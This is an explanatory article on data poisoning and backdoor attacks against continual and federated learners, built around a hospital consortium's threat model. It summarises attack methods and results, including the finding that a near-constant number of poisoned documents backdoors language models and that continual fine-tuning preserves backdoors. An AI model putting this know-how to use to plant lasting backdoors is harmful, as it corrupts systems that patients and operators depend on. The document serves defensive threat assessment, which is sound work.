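A hospital may send bad data without being dishonest, because an intruder altered its records or its staff made a mistake. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a detector cannot distinguish deliberate corruption from an arbitrary system failure. The attacks that Pawlak and colleagues tested use ordinary image corruptions such as blur, which a badly adjusted scanner could also produce. One version corrupts only half the classes in a task, so that the model learns to recognise the corruption instead of the disease. A hospital could create a similar pattern by accident if it X-rayed its sickest patients on a portable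 machine and everyone else on a fixed one.

The cause of a bad contribution still affects what the operator can do next. A careless hospital can correct and resend its data. A compromised hospital's staff have good reason to help find the intruder. A dishonest hospital may answer questions falsely and supply clean samples for an audit, so a check that depends on its cooperation proves little.

For hospital D, the threat model might look like this:

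| Question | D sends images to a central learner | D takes part in a federation |
|---|---|---|
| What does it control? | Every image and label in its delivery | Its data, its update and the image count it reports |
| What does it see? | Its own data, its place in the order and any model already released | The shared model in every round, but no other hospital's data |
| How often does it contribute? | Once, unless the operator asks again | Every round |
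| What might it want? | A backdoor, lower accuracy, or failure on another hospital's patients | The same, or a model it did little to train |
| Who might be responsible? | The hospital, an intruder or a careless employee | The same, or whoever maintains its training software |

### Matching published attacks to suppliers

Pawlak and colleagues classify seven attacks on continual learners, including their own, by the access each needs. Umer and colleagues (2020) plant backdoors. Kang and colleagues (2023) attack generative replay with a pattern that the generator fails to reproduce. Han and colleagues (2023), Abbasi and colleagues (2024) and two papers by Liu and Ditzler use the trained model to design data that cause forgetting.

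The table below lists these seven, then other kinds of access. One addition comes from *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026), a paper on defences that assumes poison in every task. Another comes from the attack on language models by Souly and colleagues, described later.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What it must see | Who could carry it out |
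|---|---|---|---|
| Pawlak and colleagues: general damage | One task's data | Nothing beyond that task | A data-only supplier |
| Kang and colleagues: forgetting | One task's data | No access to the model | A data-only supplier, if the learner uses generative replay |
| Umer and colleagues: backdoor | Data in several tasks, and inputs to the finished model | No access to the model | A repeat supplier that can also submit cases for diagnosis |
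| Abbasi and colleagues: forgetting | One task's data | The trained model | A supplier that has received the model |
| Liu and Ditzler (2022 and 2023), Han and colleagues: forgetting | Data in several tasks | The current model and data from earlier tasks | A repeat supplier with unusual access |
| *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*: backdoor | A small part of every task | Depends on the attack | Several suppliers together, or a party that handles all deliveries |
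| Souly and colleagues: backdoor | A few hundred documents | Nothing about the model | Anyone whose text enters the training data |
| Federated data poisoning | A participant's data, before training starts | The rule for combining updates | A participant, or someone who can alter its records |
| Federated model poisoning | A participant's updates, round after round | The current shared model | A participant, or an intruder in its training software |
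| Backdoored base model | The pretrained parameters | Nothing about later training | The model's provider |

Of the seven attacks that Pawlak and colleagues list, only their own and Kang's suit a supplier that delivers once and never sees the model. If the operator releases the model between tasks, Abbasi's attack becomes possible too. *PACOL* also requires samples from the task that the attacker wants the model to forget. Hospital D has none of A's images, though its own chest X-rays might be similar enough to use instead. *PACOL* is the only one of the seven that the classification lists under domain-incremental learning, the setting closest to that of the five hospitals.

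Poison in every task is a much stronger assumption. If each task's data comes from a different hospital, it would take five dishonest hospitals, or one party with access to all five deliveries, such as a contractor that labels the images for all the hospitals.

### Why 5% of the data can be half of a task

Suppose suppliers provide 10,000 images in total, and one task contains 1,000 of them. If that task's supplier corrupts half of its images, the poisoned share of all the data is

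$$0.10 \times 0.50 = 0.05 .$$

If a learner trained on the pooled data, 5% of its images would be poisoned. An exemplar-free learner trains on the untrusted supplier's task alone, where 50% of the images are poisoned. Larger contributions from the other suppliers would lower the 5% but not the 50%.

This undermines defences that assume a small amount of poison. For example, a filter that discards the 10% of images that look least like the rest would discard 1,000 images from the pooled data, enough to remove all 500 poisoned ones if it ranked them correctly. Within the task it would discard only 100, leaving at least 400 poisoned images among 900, or 44%. Its ranking would also become unreliable, because the task has no clean majority to compare against. Pawlak and colleagues raise this objection to most standard defences and add that a supplier can corrupt a small task completely.

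Their own attack depends on corrupting a high share of the images in the targeted classes. In experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the poisoned task had ten classes and a tenth of the data. The attack was strong when they corrupted every image in five of those classes (5% of all the data), but much weaker when they corrupted 80% of the images in the same five classes (4% of all the data). An operator with even a modest number of trustworthy examples for each class might therefore weaken this kind of attack.

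In a federation, a supplier's share is its weight in the average, which was 0.2 for hospital C in the earlier worked example. If C claimed to have 20,000 images instead of 2,000, the total would rise to 28,000 and C's weight to 0.71. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting the size of the data set each participant can contribute was a highly effective defence against poisoned data.

### When the number of poisoned examples matters more

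A small share of the training data gives less reassurance against backdoors. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether larger training sets dilute backdoors in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an implausible amount of text for a large language model.

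The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger ones trained on far more clean data. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in total.

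The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted an increase above 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

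The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These were narrow behaviours, and in the main experiments the output was useless text. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. It also argues that attackers find it harder to get documents into the training data than to produce enough of them, but an invited supplier can already contribute to that data.

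The figure of 250 does not apply directly to the hospitals. Souly and colleagues spread the poison throughout training, whereas a supplier's poison arrives in one block. In smaller experiments, they found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when these made up a high proportion of each batch, the group of examples used for a single parameter change. They suggest that a model must train on poisoned data for a certain number of steps to learn the behaviour. They did not expect such dense poison in realistic attacks, but a supplier that corrupted half its task would create it.

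### How realistic the assumptions are

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, questioned how many participants an attacker could control in federated learning. Research on attacks that lower accuracy had commonly assumed 20% to 50%. For Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones, which would cost over $6 billion at the paper's estimate of $25 each. The researchers considered it realistic for an attacker to corrupt the data of up to 0.1% of participants, or to forge the updates of up to 0.01%. At those levels, plain averaging still produced usable models, although forged updates lowered accuracy by ten percentage points on one benchmark.

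Chen and colleagues made a similar argument about backdoor attacks in March 2026. Many attacks are designed on the assumption that malicious participants join every round, but phone-based systems choose participants at random. If a server picks 10 of 100 participants each round, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have at least four picked in nearly every round. The chance that a particular participant is picked in five given rounds in a row is 1 in 100,000.

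Chen and colleagues then tested six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data in two settings. In the idealised setting, several attacks succeeded almost completely on many of the data sets. In the practical setting, the server chose participants at random, 1% to 10% of them were malicious, and participants' data, computing power and connections varied. The attacks' success became unstable and depended heavily on the data set. One attack reached a high success rate only when ordinary accuracy collapsed, which any operator would notice. But several attacks still worked well on images and text, and the tests included no defence. Most deployed systems may also lack a defence, since only three of the 14 federated platforms the paper lists offer rules designed to resist poisoning.

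Neither critique applies easily to five hospitals. All five join every round, so random selection does not protect them. It is unrealistic to assume that 20% of a billion phones are malicious, but one malicious hospital, the smallest possible attack here, is already 20% of the federation.

Shejwalkar and colleagues discuss federations of organisations separately, and report that poisoned data were completely ineffective there even with plain averaging. However, their simulated federation had 50 participants, so each had far less weight than one of five would. They also argue that forged updates are unlikely from banks or hospitals, which are bound by contracts and have professionally maintained software. Contracts may deter dishonesty and good maintenance makes intrusion harder, but the paper does not measure how often such organisations cheat or suffer intrusions.

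Both critiques rest on simulations and cost estimates, and neither gives a confirmed case of a contracted supplier poisoning a deployed model. The attacks on Tay and Gmail's spam filter were real, but they came from members of the public. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because a model's owner may never notice a backdoor or a small loss of accuracy. It is reasonable for the hospitals to assume that a supplier is more likely to be careless or compromised than dishonest, but still plan for a dishonest one, since any of the three could deliver a task that is half corrupted.

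## Measuring the damage from one corrupted task

The weakest attacker described so far is a supplier that delivers one task and never sees the model. Pawlak and colleagues tested how much harm such a supplier could do. They simulated clean-label attacks using distortions, such as blur and noise, that researchers normally use to test finished models. The attacker did not tune these distortions to the model. They then measured accuracy on both the attacker's task and the other suppliers' tasks.

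### Blurring every class, or only half of them

The experiments used CIFAR-100 and a similar collection with ten classes, CIFAR-10. The researchers split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, and CIFAR-100 into a first task of 50 classes followed by five tasks of ten classes each. Both sequences were class-incremental. The researchers trained a 32-layer network with LwF or EWC, and corrupted the third CIFAR-10 task or the fourth CIFAR-100 task. As a control, they trained the same network on all the tasks together, with the same images corrupted. Each result is an average over five runs.

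In the simplest attack, which the paper calls "base", the attacker blurs every image in its task. In the "bait" attack, the attacker blurs every image in half of the classes and leaves the others sharp. Bait alters half as many images, but it gives the model a false cue.

Suppose hospital D sends 500 X-rays showing pneumonia and 500 showing healthy lungs, and blurs only the pneumonia images. The rule "blurred means pneumonia" is correct for all 1,000. Blur is also easier to recognise than disease, so training can reach a low loss while the model learns little about lungs. On 200 sharp X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia, that rule labels every patient healthy and scores 50%. If D had blurred both groups, the model could not have used blur to tell them apart and would have had to learn whatever signs of disease were still visible.

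The control runs fit this explanation. When the attacker blurred one of the two classes in a CIFAR-10 task, joint training scored 46.2% on sharp test images from that task, compared with 93.6% without the attack. A model that recognised the sharp class well and never chose the blurred one would also score about 46%. Similarly, by the end of sequential training, the model almost never chose the class whose training images had been blurred, and it chose the other class far too often.

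### Where the damage fell

The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 test images after the last task. The overall score is the mean accuracy across the six tasks. The earlier-task figures can be calculated from the other columns to within about 0.2 points.

| Training | Blurred classes in the fourth task | Earlier tasks | Fourth task | Later tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | None | 30.6% | 61.7% | 69.7% | 48.8% |
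| LwF | All ten | 17.3% | 45.5% | 68.6% | 39.1% |
| LwF | Five | 23.5% | 44.3% | 62.3% | 39.9% |
| Joint | None | 68.0% | 71.3% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| Joint | All ten | 69.7% | 1.0% | 67.1% | 57.4% |
| Joint | Five | 68.8% | 36.0% | 66.6% | 62.6% |

Blurring all ten classes lowered the overall score by 9.7 points with LwF and by 10.7 points with joint training, so on this benchmark sequential training did not make the attack more damaging overall. It did change which classes were damaged. In joint training, the attacker ruined its own classes and left everyone else's almost untouched. With LwF, accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by more than 13 points, although the attacker had never seen their images.

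Pawlak and colleagues attribute the difference to the network training on the corrupted task in isolation, without clean images of the old classes. LwF probably adds to the problem, because if every new image is blurred, the network rehearses only how the old model classifies blurred images. That may do little to preserve how it classifies sharp ones.

Isolation may also explain why the attacker's own classes did better under LwF. In joint training, only those ten classes were blurred, so the model could learn to predict them only for blurred images. In the isolated task, every image was blurred, so the model had to learn other differences between the classes.

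The bait attack did less harm to earlier tasks than the base attack, but it lowered accuracy on later ones by 7.4 points, compared with 1.1 for the base attack. The researchers suspect that a false cue interferes with later learning more than a uniform change in the images does. They also found that the attack had shifted some clean images slightly into the wrong region, rather than making the model give every image much the same output. The distorted boundaries then carried over to the later tasks.

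Results on CIFAR-10 were more uneven. With LwF, blurring both classes in the task lowered the overall score by only 2.7 points, and accuracy on later tasks rose slightly. Blurring one class lowered the overall score by 14.5 points, from 60.5% to 46.0%.

### When the attack did little or no net harm

With EWC on CIFAR-10, blurring both classes raised the overall score from 18.2% to 18.6%. Accuracy fell from 20.0% to 4.2% on the poisoned task but rose on both the earlier and later tasks, probably because the model rarely chose the poisoned classes for sharp images and so stopped mistaking other classes for them. The bait attack, however, lowered the overall score to 14.8%. These runs provide little evidence about how well EWC resists poison, because the unpoisoned model was already poor, scoring 18.2% when random guessing would have scored 10%.

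On CIFAR-100, EWC scored 33.9% overall without poison, 32.9% with the base attack and 31.8% with bait. Immediately after the poisoned task, the clean run scored 27.8% on earlier tasks, while runs under two of the attacks scored 20.1% and 15.2%. By the end of training, ordinary forgetting had erased most of this difference, and accuracy on the earlier tasks was about the same in the clean and poisoned runs. An operator who measured only at the end would have missed the damage.

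### What makes the damage larger or smaller

The collection of distortions has five levels of severity. The mildest barely affected the model, and the harm grew with severity. The share of a class's images that the attacker corrupted mattered more than severity did. Once that share reached about 90%, even fairly mild distortions lowered accuracy, whereas at low shares the strongest distortions did almost nothing. A badly adjusted scanner that affects every image of a disease could therefore do more harm than one that occasionally produces a severely distorted image.

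Using several kinds of distortion usually weakened the attack. With LwF on CIFAR-100, spreading five kinds across half the classes lowered the overall score by 5.6 points, compared with 8.9 for blur alone. With EWC, however, five kinds across all ten classes lowered the score by 3.1 points, compared with 1.0 for blur alone.

The number of classes in the task also seems to matter. Pawlak and colleagues repeated the LwF experiment on Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs are twice as wide and high, with 20 classes in the poisoned task. The loss from blurring every class grew from 2.7 points with two classes to 9.7 with ten and 11.6 with twenty, while the loss from blurring half the classes fell from 14.5 to 8.9 to 6.2. One possible explanation for the fall is that blurring half the classes lets the model tell two classes apart by blur alone, but only narrows twenty down to ten, which the model must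 still separate using real features. The data sets also differ in other ways, and the experiments do not isolate this cause.

The damage also depends on the corrupted task's position in the sequence. Poisoning the first task did by far the most harm to later training, because the model started with bad features, which made good ones harder to learn afterwards. The researchers consider this less worrying in practice, since an operator has more control over the first task than over any other. This gives the five hospitals a reason to begin with the best-checked data or a trusted public model.

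Strengthening the protection of old knowledge did not solve the problem. When the researchers raised the weight on LwF's distillation term from 1 to 10, the bait attack's harm to later tasks fell from 12.6 points to 7.4, but its harm to earlier tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1. With three earlier tasks and two later ones, the contribution to the overall loss was

$$\frac{3(3.1)+2(12.6)}{6}\approx 5.8 \quad\text{before, and}\quad \frac{3(7.1)+2(7.4)}{6}\approx 6.0 \quad\text{after.}$$

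The stronger protection setting mostly moved the harm from future suppliers to past ones, perhaps partly because a model with stronger protection remembers more of its old tasks and so has more to lose. Poisoned data could not harm a completely frozen model, but such a model could not learn from any supplier.

### How stored examples contain the harm

Keeping a small archive of old images confined the damage to the attacker's own classes, as joint training had. In the paper's appendix, the learner kept 2,000 images, 4% of CIFAR's 50,000 training images, and mixed them into later training. On CIFAR-10, blurring both classes of a task reduced accuracy on that task from 74.8% to zero. Accuracy on the earlier tasks rose from 73.9% to 74.7%, and on the later ones from 86.4% to 86.9%. Overall accuracy still fell from 79.1% to 64.6%.

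The five hospitals have ruled out such an archive, and losing its protection is one drawback of the decision. Public chest X-rays might replace some of that protection, but the experiment does not show how much, because its stored images came from the earlier tasks.

Pawlak and colleagues also warn that their test guaranteed clean stored images, since only one task was ever corrupt. A real archive would also include some of the malicious supplier's images. *Catastrophic Learning*, published in August 2026, reports that three continual-learning methods, including ones that replay stored examples, were highly vulnerable across more than 4,480 simulations on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The attacks aim to stop the model from learning a particular task, possibly one that has not arrived yet.

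The simplest of these attacks labels images in one task as a class due in a later one, such as calling a handwritten 2 a 9 before any real 9s arrive. The attacker needs no access to the model but must know a label from another task. If the hospitals' agreement says that D will add tuberculosis, C knows such a label in advance. Replaying stored examples could make this worse, because the model would train on C's mislabelled images alongside D's correct ones.

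### Attacks designed to cause forgetting

The attacker uses ordinary blur, a crude attack, because they know too little to design a better one. In several earlier papers, from 2022 and 2023, the attacker has more information and aims to make the model forget.

Some of these attacks depend on how a single training step affects an old task. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the slope of the new task's loss with respect to the parameters, and $g_{\text{old}}$ the slope of the old task's loss. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, which changes the old loss by approximately

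$$-\eta\, g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}} .$$

Suppose $\eta=0.1$ and $g_{\text{old}}=(1,\,0.5)$. If an honest supplier's data gives $g_{\text{new}}=(0.2,\,0.6)$, the dot product of the two gradients is 0.5 and the old loss falls by about 0.05. If a malicious supplier's data gives $g_{\text{new}}=(-0.8,\,0.6)$, the dot product is −0.5 and the old loss rises by about the same amount. In both cases the step lowers the loss on the new data, so the training log looks normal. An attacker who can estimate $g_{\text{old}}$ can search for small changes to its images that make the dot product negative. The penalty in EWC resists the resulting parameter change but does not detect that it is malicious.

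In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) attacked one chosen old task. Their attacker has the current model and the training data for every task, which is far more than hospital D would have. The attacker adds faint noise to the new images, chosen to raise the loss on the target task while keeping the model's answers on the other old tasks nearly unchanged. They tested the attack on five tasks made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. With EWC, accuracy on the first task was 90.3% without the attack, 86.6% with random noise in the new images, and 60.1% with the designed noise. Accuracy on the other four tasks stayed above 93%.

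The attack did much less damage when each task contained a different pair of digits. Accuracy on the first task fell only from 43.2% to 38.3%, and EWC had already forgotten most of that task. Accuracy on other tasks changed unpredictably. In one run with a related method, the attack on the first task raised accuracy on the third by 12 points and lowered it on the fourth by 13. Han and colleagues attribute this to shapes that digits share, such as the strokes in 1 and 7, which make it hard to damage one task without affecting others.

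In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler began with label flipping, a blunter attack that adds mislabelled images from an earlier task to a later one. Training on these images teaches the model wrong answers about the earlier task. PACOL aims for the same effect with correctly labelled images from the later task, altered to push the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled ones would. In the strongest version, the attacker has the current model and the target task's data. In the weakest, the attacker has only a sample of similar data and uses it to train a substitute model, whose design may differ from the target model's.

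One of their benchmarks resembles the hospitals' situation, because every task contains the same ten digits, rotated to a different angle in each task. The attacker poisoned the last two of five tasks to make the model forget the first. The table gives accuracy on that first task when 5% of the training data in the last two tasks was poison.

| Learning method | No attack | PACOL, least access | PACOL, most access | Label flipping |
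|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 63.2% | 59.6% | 55.7% | 33.0% |
| Generative replay | 93.3% | 87.0% | 83.4% | 16.5% |

Label flipping did far more harm than PACOL, though it requires images from the old task and a person can spot the wrong labels more easily. Generative replay started with much higher accuracy and lost more of it. Mislabelling even 1% of images lowered its accuracy to 49.6%, so rehearsing imitation data offers less protection than the results with stored images might suggest. With generative replay on photographs of house numbers, poisoning 5% of the data lowered first-task accuracy from 71.0% to between 59% and 62% with PACOL, and to 14.7% with label flipping. The effect was small on CIFAR-10, where poisoning 3% of the data lowered first-task accuracy from 78.3% to about 75% or 76% with PACOL, and to 71.9% with label flipping.

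An attacker who has the model may be able to approximate old data even after it has been deleted. In *BrainWash*, Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023) gave their attacker the current parameters and the clean data for the next task, but no earlier data and no information about the learning method. The attacker used the model to reconstruct rough substitutes for the old images, then designed noise to raise the loss on them. In an experiment with EWC, noise designed with these substitutes caused 28.8 points of forgetting, about as much as noise designed with the real images.

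Forgetting here means the average fall in accuracy on earlier tasks since the model first learned them. In the main experiment, which split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks, forgetting under EWC was 5.2 points with a clean final task, 12.2 with random noise and 29.1 with designed noise of the same maximum strength. A "cautious" version of the attack, designed to keep accuracy on the current task high, caused 24.7 points of forgetting but still lowered current-task accuracy from 68.3% to 42.2%. An operator with clean test images for that task would have had good reason to investigate.

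Abbasi and colleagues also tested a stronger penalty, but it reduced the forgetting only slightly, and the model performed worse overall. A better precaution for the hospitals may be to withhold the current model from D until D has delivered its images, because the attack starts from the model's parameters.

A weakness specific to generative replay lets an attacker delay the damage. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, assume an attacker that can alter the current task's data but cannot see the victim's classifier or generator. The attacker trains its own substitutes for them, then mislabels some images and adds a small pattern to them that the generator is unlikely to reproduce.

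While the real images are available, the classifier can learn to associate the pattern with the wrong labels, so it still classifies ordinary images correctly. Later, the generator produces imitations that keep many of the wrong labels but lack the pattern. Training on these mislabelled images makes the classifier forget the task. The attack uses a backdoor during training but doesn't require a trigger in the images the finished model will classify.

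On pairs of handwritten digits, accuracy on each current task stayed close to 100%, but accuracy on past tasks fell to around 25% after the model moved on. Without the attack, the same model remembered past tasks well. In those runs, a quarter of the images carried the pattern and a wrong label. When the share was 5%, past-task accuracy stayed above 70% in one experiment but fell to 35% in another that used a differently designed substitute model, so the size of the effect is hard to predict. On CIFAR-10, the attack removed all the benefit of replay, and accuracy on past tasks fell to zero.

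Kang and colleagues also tried a fixed white square as the pattern. The generator reproduced it in nearly the same share of images as in the training data, and a new classifier trained on the generated images learned the backdoor. A generator can therefore cause trouble by dropping a pattern but keeping its wrong label, or by preserving both.

### How far the small benchmarks carry over

These experiments show that the mechanisms work, but their results are a poor guide to what would happen in a hospital system. CIFAR photographs are 32 pixels wide, and the digit images are even simpler. A chest X-ray has far more detail, and the important signs may occupy only a small part of it. Blur that leaves a photographed ship recognisable might remove a faint shadow on an X-ray, or it might be so obvious that a technician rejects the image.

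Another difference is that Pawlak and colleagues add new classes with every task, whereas the hospitals mostly label the same conditions on different patients and scanners. Later hospitals would keep supplying examples of pneumonia, which might repair some of the damage from D, but they could also suffer more directly from a false rule about what pneumonia looks like. PACOL's rotated digits are the closest test of this situation, but they are still very different from medical images.

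Many of the models were also weak before any attack. On CIFAR-100, clean LwF scored 19 points below joint training, about twice the drop caused by the single poisoned task. The experiments do not cover prompts on a large pretrained network or separate modules. Hu and Duan leave large networks and replay methods to future work, so their theory does not cover those cases either.

### Testing past, current and later tasks

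An operator can still use the same measurements as the experiments. The operator needs the accuracy on every hospital's images after each stage of training, and a comparison run without the suspected hospital. The figures below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Test images from | After C | After D | After E | After E, without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 84% | 76% | 73% | 81% |
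| Hospital B | 86% | 80% | 77% | 83% |
| Hospital C | 90% | 83% | 79% | 86% |
| Hospital D | | 88% | 85% | 74% |
| Hospital E | | | 78% | 86% |

If the operator checked only the current task after training on D's images, it would see 88% accuracy and continue training. That score may be unreliable if the validation images also came from D. Accuracy on A, B and C fell by an average of seven points. Some forgetting is normal, so the operator should compare this fall with the drop on A and B when C joined.

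Harm to E is harder to notice, because 78% might simply mean that E's patients are difficult to diagnose. For the last column, the operator returns to the model saved before D's task and trains it on E's images. The result is 86%, so training on D's images first lowered E's score by eight points. This comparison requires a second training run, and it does not show that D acted dishonestly, since honest but unusual images could have the same effect.

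The hospitals can do this without breaking their rule against storing images centrally. Each keeps a labelled test set on its own machines, runs every new version of the model on it and returns only the scores. The agreement should require this even after a hospital has finished contributing, or nobody can measure the later damage to its patients. Someone outside D should check its scores, ideally on images of similar patients from another source.

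The operator should keep separate scores for each hospital and diagnosis, because an average can hide damage to one task. In the experiment by Han and colleagues with scrambled digits, the attack lowered the average over all five tasks from 94.8% to 88.0%, while the targeted task lost 30 points. The bait attack can similarly ruin one class while its neighbour appears unaffected. The operator should also repeat the tests after each new supplier, because the attack on generative replay does its damage only after the model moves on to the next task.

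## Testing for hidden triggers that outlast later training

The accuracy tests described so far use ordinary images, so they cannot reveal a backdoor. Researchers measure a backdoor by its *attack success rate*, the share of triggered images that the model classifies as the attacker wants, and by the model's *clean accuracy*, its accuracy on images without the trigger. An effective backdoor has a high success rate and barely changes clean accuracy.

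Backdoors often fade when a model trains on new, clean data, because nothing in that data reinforces the response to the trigger. But a continual learner's protection against forgetting may preserve a backdoor even when later suppliers contribute clean data.

### Why many backdoors fade

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three well-known kinds of backdoor in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks, then trained an LwF learner on the other four. They used heat maps to show which parts of an image most influenced the prediction. At first the trigger had the most influence, and the model classified a triggered photograph of a dog as a cat. As training went on, the dog's face became more influential, and all three attacks on that photograph failed after two or three new tasks.

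Although these attacks faded, their average success rate over the five tasks was still between 73% and 75% because they worked well early on. A hospital that used the model soon after the poisoned delivery would have been exposed.

To explain why other backdoors last, Guo and colleagues tracked the 200 neurons that mattered most to the first task and 200 random ones. They ranked the neurons with the same kind of importance measure as EWC. After four more tasks, the weights of the important neurons had changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for the random ones. Different tasks relied on mostly different neurons, with an overlap of at most 6.4% between any two tasks, so later training changed the neurons that the first task needed very little. A backdoor that depended on those neurons survived, while one that depended on random neurons failed from the second task onwards.

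This learner replayed stored examples and had no EWC-style penalty on parameter changes, so a penalty did not cause the stability. In a separate test on handwritten digits, EWC did reduce parameter changes, to 3.93 by the paper's measure, compared with 9.52 for the replay method.

The attackers in these experiments could alter the training code or control the whole training of one task, which gave them more power than a hospital that only sends images. The small overlap between tasks may not hold for the hospitals either, since all five supply chest X-rays and their tasks probably rely on many of the same neurons.

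### How preserving a skill can preserve a backdoor

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, add a second part to the explanation. A backdoor is more likely to last if the parameter changes that improve ordinary performance also suit the backdoor. They derive an upper limit on how far the backdoor's loss can rise during later training, provided that the loss on the original clean task does not rise. Combining some of their constants gives

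$$\text{rise in backdoor loss} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - \kappa\,\Delta\cos\varphi .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the greatest distance the parameters move, and $\beta$ and $\kappa$ are positive constants. The term $\cos\varphi$ is the similarity between the gradients of the clean task and the backdoor, and equals 1 when the two gradients point the same way.

Suppose both constants are 1. If the parameters move by 0.8 and the similarity is 0.2, the limit is $0.32-0.16=0.16$, so the backdoor may fade. If the similarity is 0.6 instead, the limit is $0.32-0.48=-0.16$, so the backdoor's loss must fall. The loss must also fall if the similarity stays at 0.2 but the parameters move by only 0.3, because the limit is then $0.045-0.06=-0.015$. Methods that prevent forgetting often keep this movement small.

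Cui and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.20 for an ordinary trigger and 0.60 for one designed to last. After clean training on the same task, the ordinary trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 70%, while the other's stayed at 100%.

They then tested the puzzle directly on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker planted a lasting backdoor in how the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The user then trained the model on clean reviews, followed by mathematics and programming in one of three ways.

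| Later training | Attack success | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
| Updating with clean reviews replayed | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
| Freezing some of the parameters | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

Both methods for retaining the old task also preserved the backdoor completely, even though the replayed reviews contained no triggers. The table does not show how much results varied across repeated runs, but the differences in attack success are large.

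Preserving a skill does not keep every backdoor working. The success rate of an ordinary trigger made of rare words had already dropped to 0% in this model after the clean training on reviews, and to 4% in a different, billion-parameter model. The attacker in the study poisons the model before releasing it, so the closest equivalent for the hospitals is whoever trained their base model. All the models in the study are small by current standards.

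### One supplier and 25 altered images

*Attack on Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2025) studies an attacker much more like hospital D. Each class of images comes from a different supplier, and the attacker supplies just one. It cannot change labels, and it has no access to the model, the training procedure or the other suppliers' data. It adds a faint pattern to at most 25 of its own images, aiming to make the finished model assign any image with that pattern to the attacker's class.

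The experiments tested the attack on six prompt-based learners. Most of the experiments used ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and other depictions of 200 kinds of object, split into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. The attacker's class was in the first task, so the backdoor had to last through all the later ones. The table shows results for four of the learners, averaged over three runs. The other two were variants of L2P and DualPrompt, and the attack's success rates on them were within a percentage point of those on the originals.

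| Learner | Attack success, 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | Change in clean accuracy, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.76% | 99.56% | 98.24% | −0.83 points |
| DualPrompt | 99.57% | 99.26% | 96.17% | −0.21 points |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.65% | 94.66% | 93.79% | −0.09 points |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.16% | 96.55% | 71.27% | −0.04 points |

In all these runs, clean accuracy never fell by more than about one point, so an operator who tested only ordinary images would have had no reason to suspect anything.

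The 25 images were about 0.1% of the training data, but a much larger share of the attacker's own delivery. With 200 classes of equal size, they would be a fifth of one class. A reviewer who examined ten random images from that class would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one altered image, but could still miss the faint pattern.

*Backdoor Attack in Prompt-Based Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2024), an earlier version of the study with longer appendices, also reports results for different numbers of altered images. With L2P and ten tasks, the attack succeeded 13.8% of the time with two altered images and 91.9% with five. The appendix table does not support the accompanying text's claim of over 90% success at an even lower poisoning rate. If only five images in the class carried the pattern, the reviewer's chance of picking one would drop to about 35%.

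### Why the trigger reaches other suppliers' classes

The trigger changes the query that a learner such as L2P uses to select prompts for an image. In the earlier example with three keys, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), an ordinary X-ray had the query (0.8, 0.6), and the learner used the first two prompts. If a trigger moved the query to (−0.6, 0.8), its similarities to the keys would be −0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, so the learner would use the second and third prompts.

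Nguyen and colleagues found this kind of change in DualPrompt. It selected a range of prompts for ordinary images but consistently selected the same ones for triggered images. Those prompts steered the frozen network towards the attacker's class.

The attacker doesn't need other suppliers' images, because the learner passes every image through the same frozen network and chooses prompts from the same set. The trigger changes which prompts the learner uses, so its effect depends much less on what the image shows. In a test with 200 bird species, attacks prepared with either of two unrelated public image collections succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. Success with L2P also stayed above 99% when the attacker's class arrived in the fourth or last of ten ImageNet-R tasks, so the backdoor worked on images from earlier suppliers as well as later ones.

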